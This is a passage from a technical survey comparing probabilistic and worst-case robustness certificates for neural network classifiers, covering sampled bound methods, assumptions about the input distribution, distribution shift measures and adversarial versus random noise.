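The uniform linear example shows how missing an extreme in sampling could invalidate a bound. Suppose a first-layer neuron receives the input z = 5σ‖w‖ + w·(X − μ), with 784 equal weights. In 350,000 random draws, w·(X − μ) typically falls no lower than about −4.5σ‖w‖, so the neuron appears always active. Without a large correction, PT-LiRPA would replace ReLU(z) with z. But at the worst corner of the box, z is −43σ‖w‖ and the ReLU returns zero. If the neuron has a negative weight in the margin, the supposed lower bound is then too high by 43σ‖w‖ times the size of that weight. An adversary could choose this corner even though random noise almost never reaches it.

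A small example in the paper shows the same effect. After 10,000 samples and the correction, the estimated output range of a two-input network is −34.02 to 18.83, which misses the true maximum of 18.89. Passing the sampled ranges through CROWN widens the result to −34.91 to 24.3, which contains the true range. The slack in the relaxation can therefore compensate for errors in the sampled ranges, but is not guaranteed to. On a digit classifier small enough for an exact solver, the bounds contained the true range for all ten outputs and were tighter than those of α-CROWN, an improved version of CROWN.

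The table gives the average certified radii for ten images per network, at a stated confidence of 99% for the two probabilistic methods.

| Network | CROWN, worst case | PROVEN | PT-LiRPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 layers of 1,024, ReLU | 0.036 | 0.056 | 0.056 |
| MNIST, 3 layers of 1,024, ReLU | 0.031 | 0.035 | 0.067 |
| MNIST, 4 layers of 1,024, sigmoid | 0.020 | 0.022 | 0.055 |
| CIFAR, 5 layers of 2,048, ReLU | 0.0024 | 0.0026 | 0.0087 |
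| CIFAR, 7 layers of 1,024, ReLU | 0.0020 | 0.0021 | 0.0047 |

The gain over PROVEN is largest on the deeper networks, which supports the earlier conclusion that wide neuron ranges cause much of the relaxation gap. The radii for digits are still only about a tenth of those that Anderson and Sojoudi certified for uniform noise by sampling the margin directly.

On two image benchmarks from a competition, with 96 problems in total, a leading worst-case verifier, α,β-CROWN, ran out of time on eight problems. PT-LiRPA classified all eight as safe, in less than a third of the total time. PT-LiRPA first searches for an unsafe input by gradient descent, which would catch some of the corners that random samples miss. But it also splits a problem into pieces and samples new ranges for each, without dividing the permitted error among them. Since α,β-CROWN did not decide these eight problems, the experiment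 cannot show whether PT-LiRPA's answers to them are correct.

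## What must be known about the input distribution

Every bound so far depends on an assumption about the input X and can be false if that assumption is false. The methods differ widely in how much they assume.

### From a full distribution to samples alone

Branch and bound, neuron splitting and probabilistic stars require the full distribution of X, because they add up the probabilities of pieces of the input space. PROVEN's certificate for bounded noise requires only independent coordinates with mean zero and a known range. The Chebyshev ellipsoid and Kishida's method require a mean and a covariance matrix. *Make Sure You're Unsure* takes a set of distributions as input, on the grounds that the precise noise distribution is usually unknown. Scenario optimisation requires only independent samples.

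The table lists the bound that each assumption gives in the uniform version of the linear example, with 784 pixels and a nominal margin of 4σ‖w‖.

| Assumption about the noise | Bound | Certified failure level |
|---|---|---|
| Full distribution | Exact calculation | 0.0031% |
| Independent, sub-Gaussian with parameter σ | Chernoff | 0.034% |
| Independent, mean zero, known range and variance | Bernstein | 0.062% |
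| Known mean and covariance | One-sided Chebyshev | 5.9% |
| Independent, mean zero, known range | Hoeffding | 6.9% |
| Known mean and range | Straight line | 92% |
| Known range | Worst-case proof | None |
| 11,508 independent samples | Zero-failure test | 0.1%, with δ = 10⁻⁵ |

Bernstein's inequality is similar to Hoeffding's but also uses the variance. Here it comes within a factor of two of the Chernoff bound, so given independent pixels with known range and variance, knowing the exact noise distribution adds little. If either independence or the variance is unknown, the bound rises about a hundredfold.

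Knowing the covariance is neither a stronger nor a weaker assumption than knowing the range and independence. The Chebyshev bound in the table is slightly lower than Hoeffding's only because it uses the true variance. Noise confined to [−r, r] can have a variance of up to 3σ², which would raise the one-sided Chebyshev bound to 16%.

The last row assumes less than the others only when the samples are real inputs, recorded in the conditions in which the network will run. In Anderson and Sojoudi's experiments, a computer generates the noise, so the engineer has already specified the full distribution. Real recordings are expensive, and a failure level of one in a million would require millions of them. They must also be independent, which successive video frames are not, and for a classifier, somebody must label them correctly.

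### Small errors in the noise model

Suppose the noise is Gaussian, as modelled, but every pair of pixels has a correlation of 0.01 instead of zero. Each pixel's own distribution is unchanged, but the variance of the margin grows by a factor of 1 + 783 × 0.01, or about 8.8, because the 784 small effects cancel less. The failure probability rises from 0.0032% to 8.9%.

A shift in brightness has a similar effect. If the noise lowers every pixel by 0.1σ on average, the margin falls by 2.8σ‖w‖ and the failure probability rises to 11.5%. Neither an analytic bound computed from the original model nor a million samples drawn from it would reveal either error, but a few dozen real inputs probably would.

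The shape of the distribution matters too, even when the mean and covariance are correct. Kishida tested a classifier for 8 × 8 digit images on six input distributions that had the same mean and covariance as the images of the digit 6. The classifier made no errors on uniform or normal inputs, but it misclassified 1.4% to 2.7% of lognormal, Weibull and power-law inputs, and 5.7% of inputs from Student's t-distribution, which has heavy tails. All these rates are below the 20% level used for the certificate.

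### Distribution shift measured by total variation

A standard way to allow for such errors is to assume that the deployment distribution Q is close to the model P. The total variation distance between them is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any one event. "The output is unsafe" is an event, so if the distance is at most η and the model's failure probability is at most ε,

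Q(g(X) < 0) ≤ ε + η.

No smaller bound is possible without further information, because the deployed system could, with probability η, receive an input from a condition that the model omits, such as a dirty lens, and the network could fail on every such input.

Suppose this happens in one input out of 1,000, so η = 0.001. A certified bound of 5% rises to 5.1%, which hardly matters, but a bound of one in a million rises to 1,001 in a million. Almost all of the new bound comes from η, so the effort of proving the smaller ε is wasted.

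Keeping the total at two in a million requires η ≤ 10⁻⁶. In the Gaussian example, if all the errors have the same sign, the engineer would then have to know each pixel's mean to within about a ten-millionth of σ. An error of 0.01σ per pixel gives η = 11%, although the true failure probability rises only to 0.01%.

Estimating η from deployment data does not help. Showing that fewer than one input in a million comes from an omitted condition, with a sampling risk of 10⁻⁵, takes 11.5 million real inputs. Running the network on those inputs and checking the results would certify the failure level directly, without a model of the input distribution.

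Other measures of distance give somewhat better bounds for rare failures. If the Kullback–Leibler divergence of Q from P, an average log-ratio of their densities, is at most 0.01, a certified failure probability of one in a million under P becomes a bound of 0.16% under Q. A Gaussian shift of that size has η = 5.6%. A stronger assumption is that no event is more than c times as likely under Q as under P. The failure probability under Q is then at most cε, which stays small when ε is small. But this assumes that any condition with probability zero under P also has probability zero under Q.

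Hashemi, Lindemann and Deshmukh (2024), in *Statistical Reachability Analysis of Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems under Distribution Shift*, build the total variation bound into conformal prediction. They train a neural network to predict the trajectories of a simulated system, then use further simulations to find a limit that the prediction error rarely exceeds. To guarantee coverage of 1 − ε after a shift of η, they choose a limit that holds with probability 1 − ε + η in simulation. If ε ≤ η, no such limit exists, however many simulations they run.

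They tested this by increasing the noise after calibration. The table shows how often the error stayed within the limit in the changed system.

| System | Change in the noise | Estimated η | Required coverage | With correction | Without correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter | Variance × 1.8 | 0.14 | 80% | 88.6% | 70.9% |
| Quadcopter | Variance × 2.2 | 0.24 | 70% | 80.5% | 49.6% |
| Oscillator | Standard deviation × 1.38 | 0.21 | 77% | 95.9% | 55.7% |

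The correction preserves the guarantee, which would have failed each time if the shift had been ignored. But the required levels are only 70% to 80%, because noise that is 34% to 48% stronger uses up most of the permitted failures.

Hashemi and colleagues also reduce η by comparing the distributions of the prediction error instead of the whole trajectory. Processing two random inputs in the same way never increases the total variation distance between their distributions. For a network, one can likewise compare the distributions of the margin. If the noise in the linear example is 1% stronger than modelled, the distance is about 16% for the full input but 0.5% for the margin. However, measuring the distance for the margin requires running the network on deployment inputs, and 0.5% is still far more than one in a million.

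In practice, a guarantee needs some limit on the shift. Prinster, Stanton and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution*, prove that conformal prediction extends in theory to any joint distribution of the data, but they call the general case "exceedingly impractical to compute". Their practical algorithms cover shifts that a learning system causes by choosing its own data. *Adversarially and Distributionally Robust Virtual Energy Storage Systems via the Scenario Approach* (2025) similarly states that, in scenario optimisation, provable guarantees are extremely hard to obtain without some connection between the original and shifted distributions. The survey *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (2024) explicitly assumes a bound on the shift and notes that one can estimate it empirically.

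### Wasserstein sets

Total variation does not depend on how far inputs move. Rounding every pixel to a whole grey level barely changes an image, but it moves all the probability onto a grid that has probability zero under Gaussian noise, so η = 1 and the bound is useless.

*Distributionally Robust PAC-Bayesian Control* (2026) defines the 1-Wasserstein distance between two distributions as the smallest average distance that inputs must be moved to turn one distribution into the other. A Wasserstein set contains all distributions within distance D of P, which can include distributions that produce inputs impossible under P. *Certifiably Robust Model Evaluation in Federated Learning under Meta-Distributional Shifts* (2024) points out that this is an advantage over measures based on density ratios.

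This tolerance requires something of the network in return, because a tiny movement can turn a safe input into an unsafe one. Pair each deployment input X′ with the model input X from which it was moved, so that the average distance between them is at most D. If X′ is unsafe, then either X has an unsafe point within distance R, or X′ has moved further than R. By Markov's inequality, the second event has probability at most D/R. For any R > 0,

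Q(g(X′) < 0) ≤ P(some point within R of X is unsafe) + D/R.

The first term depends on the worst case in the neighbourhood of a random input. A Lipschitz constant L for the margin gives one bound, since no point within R of X can be unsafe if g(X) ≥ LR. The review *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) describes this close connection between Wasserstein sets and Lipschitz constants. *Wasserstein-regularized Conformal Prediction under General Distribution Shift* (2025) instead uses a bound M on the density of a score, which here would be the margin. The failure probability then rises by at most √(2MD), where D is the distance between the two distributions of the margin.

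Suppose σ is ten grey levels in the Gaussian example and a camera rounds each pixel to the nearest level. The vector of rounding errors over the 784 pixels then has an average length of about 0.81σ. The table compares the resulting bounds.

| What is known about the rounding | Bound on the failure probability |
|---|---|
| Total variation distance is 1 | None |
| D = 0.81σ, density of the margin bounded | 80% |
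| D = 0.81σ, Lipschitz constant known, best R | 39% |
| No pixel moves by more than half a grey level | 0.47% |
| Exact effect | About 0.003% |

The fourth row is much better because it limits every movement instead of the average, so the term D/R disappears. A limit on the average allows a few inputs to move a long way. For D/R to add at most one in a million, the network has to tolerate movements a million times as large as the average one. Wasserstein sets are therefore no better suited than total variation to certificates at the one-in-a-million level.

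Pantazis and Chong (2026), in *Data-driven Reachable Set Estimation with Tunable Adversarial and Wasserstein Distributional Guarantees*, apply this bound to scenario optimisation. They fit sets that should contain each sampled trajectory and every perturbation of it up to a radius R. The program may leave some trajectories outside at a penalty, and they compute ε from the number of trajectories that lie outside or determine the fitted sets. If the deployment distribution is within a distance D of the sampled one, the level is at most ε + D/R.

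They simulated a system with two state variables over 25 steps, then shifted the means slightly and made the noise about 5% stronger. In all the tests, new trajectories left the fitted sets less often than the bound allows, which is weak evidence that the bound is tight. Their value of D is 0.0243, so D/R is at most 10% only if R is at least 0.243. With R = 0.03, the perturbation size in an earlier experiment of theirs, D/R would be 81%. They warn that D/R can become large for very different distributions unless the designer adjusts R, but a larger R makes the fitted sets larger.

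### One input or a whole population

Most certificates in the earlier sections cover noise around one nominal input, such as a particular image of a seven, and do not extend to other images, even other sevens. Weng and colleagues average certified radii over ten images, which summarises the results for those images but does not provide a guarantee for others.

A population certificate bounds the failure probability when the nominal input is random too. Mangal, Nori and Orso, in *Checking Probabilistic Properties of Neural Networks via Symbolic Methods and Sampling*, argue for such global properties because the real process a network models generates the network's inputs at random. They concede that the input distribution is usually unknown and propose approximating it from the available data.

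Sampling can easily certify ε = 0.1% for a population of noisy images. The test draws 11,508 independent images, adds one new noise vector to each and passes if the network classifies all of them correctly. This bounds the average failure rate over images, which can hide large differences between them. A failure rate of 0.1% could mean that every image fails once in 1,000 times, or that one image in 1,000 always fails. The average implies only that at most 1% of images have a failure probability above 10%.

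To limit these differences, an engineer can certify the network separately for the noise around each image. If an analytic bound certifies a failure probability of at most one in a million for each of 1,146 random images, then at most 1% of the population lacks such a certificate, with sampling risk 10⁻⁵. The failure probability for the whole population is at most the sum of the two levels, 1.0001%. As with total variation, the larger term dominates, so certifying more images improves the population certificate far more than strengthening the proofs for individual images.

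### Random noise and adversaries

A failure probability applies to inputs drawn at random, not to inputs chosen by an adversary. In the Gaussian example, random noise causes a failure about three times in 100,000, but an adversary who knows the weights can cause one every time by lowering each pixel by slightly more than σ/7. This change has a length of 4σ, which is smaller than the ordinary noise, of length 28σ, that the network almost always tolerates. An adversary who knows nothing about the weights still has a 96% chance of finding a failure if they can submit 100,000 noisy copies of the image.

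Making failures rarer also does not help against an attacker if some remain. *Computational Efficiency in Multivariate Adversarial Risk Analysis Models* (2021) notes that the probability of an attack depends on the defender's decisions when an intelligent adversary observes them. A power-grid example in *Towards a Theory of Quantitative Vulnerability Analysis for Engineering Systems* (2026) shows how this changes the choice of design. One design fails with a probability of 0.1%, but its worst scenario leaves 1,000 units of energy demand unserved. Another fails 5% of the time but never leaves more than 20 units unserved. The first is better against random faults if the aim is to make failures rare, but the second is better against an attacker.

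Researchers who favour random models reply that no adversary chooses most disturbances. Anderson and Sojoudi hold that random uncertainty often describes reality more accurately than worst-case uncertainty, and that the deterministic robustness level is too strict for many applications. Mangal and colleagues suggest that a network might reasonably count as robust if it lacks robustness only at very unlikely inputs. They add that training is random, so a trained network is unlikely to behave correctly on its entire input space. If they are right, a worst-case verifier will reject almost every network when the input set is large.

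The argument for worst-case verification is strongest where failures are severe or somebody gains from them. Kishida argues that rare but severe events are unacceptable in safety-critical systems. Small failure probabilities also add up with use. A camera that takes 30 frames a second produces a million frames in about nine hours. *Risk Analysis and Design Against Adversarial Actions* (Campi, Carè and colleagues, 2025) gives face recognition and medical diagnosis as critical applications in which someone may have altered the images.

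Worst-case proofs also depend on a model of the input, but a simpler one, which assumes only that the input stays in a certain set. This assumption can fail. For example, a sticker on a traffic sign can change a few pixels by far more than the radius r of a typical box. As long as the input stays in the set, the proof holds for every distribution, so neither correlated pixels nor a shift in brightness can invalidate it. *Make Sure You're Unsure* treats the worst-case problem as a special case of the probabilistic one, in which the set of input distributions consists of all those that put their whole probability on a single point of the box.

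The choice between a probabilistic guarantee and a worst-case proof therefore depends on whether an attacker can alter the input. A small failure probability under random noise offers no protection against an attacker. But if nobody can alter the input, requiring a worst-case proof means rejecting networks that almost never fail, such as the one in the uniform example.

Many real attackers control only part of the input. For example, someone can put a sticker on a traffic sign but cannot choose which signs a car will pass. Campi and colleagues define adversarial risk for such attackers as the probability that a given region around a random input contains at least one failing point. For models trained by a form of convex optimisation, they bound this risk from sampled data without assuming a particular distribution. For a fixed network, the zero-failure test gives a similar guarantee if a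 worst-case verifier checks the region around each sampled input, instead of the network being run once on that input. If the verifier proves that the neighbourhoods of 1,146 random images contain no failures, an attacker confined to such neighbourhoods can succeed on at most 1% of the population, with a sampling risk of 10⁻⁵.
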